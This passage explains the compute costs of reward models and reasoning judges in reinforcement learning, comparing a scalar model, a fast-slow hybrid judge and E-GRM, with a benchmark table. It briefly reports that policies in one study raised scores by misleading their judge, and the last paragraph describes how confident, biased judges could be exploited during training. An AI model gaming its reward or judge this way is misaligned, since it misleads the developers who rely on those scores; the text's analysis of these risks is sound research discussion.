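A scalar reward model adds little time to training. Two maths runs by Yin and colleagues used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the reward. The run with answer checks took 2.6 hours, and the run with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model took 3.0 hours.

Running a reasoning judge can take as much computing power as training the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. The resulting policies got higher gold-standard scores by misleading the judge.

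A reward model can use less compute by writing a judgement only when a quick verdict is uncertain. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to do both. It first picks the better of two responses with a single token, "A" or "B". If the probabilities of the two tokens are close and a second measure of confidence is also low, it then writes out its reasoning.

An 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give a quick verdict and 27 seconds to give a written one. The table shows accuracy in percent and the hybrid's savings compared with always writing a verdict.

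| | Quick only | Always written | Hybrid | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The hybrid matches the accuracy of full reasoning, but on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it uses nearly as much computation. It would therefore save little for a developer who needs a judge for difficult tasks.

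The judge also compares responses in pairs, which is awkward for reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements per prompt, or 28,672 for 1,024 prompts. At 27 seconds each, these would take about 215 processor-hours, compared with less than one hour for quick verdicts. Processing many pairs at once or comparing fewer pairs would reduce both figures, but the gap would remain large.

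More training data can be an alternative to more reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 83.2 on the same three benchmarks, only 1.1 points below the hybrid, without generating written judgements. It was trained on millions of preference pairs, compared with 20,000 for the hybrid. A developer who can download the scalar model would gain very little average accuracy from the extra computation that written judgements require.

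E-GRM, the model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produces five quick answers and accepts the most common one if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On the MATH dataset, 58 percent of the problems needed no written reasoning.

The paper's text reports cuts of 62 percent in response time and 49 percent in computation, but its results table shows smaller ones. Compared with a basic version that always reasons, response time falls 39 percent, from 3.6 to 2.2 seconds, and computation falls 34 percent, from 23.7 to 15.7 trillion operations. The 49 percent appears to be the increase in computation when the researchers switched the shortcut off. Accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the shortcut than without it, so unnecessary reasoning may sometimes introduce mistakes.

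Both methods treat confidence as a sign of correctness, which is risky when a judge is biased. If the judge reliably prefers warm answers, all five quick verdicts will favour the warm claim that 91 is prime, and the judge will never move on to written reasoning, where it could factorise 91. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the hybrid accepted 5,687 quick verdicts, and written reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. But those tests used fixed benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning would make responses that exploit a confident mistake more common.
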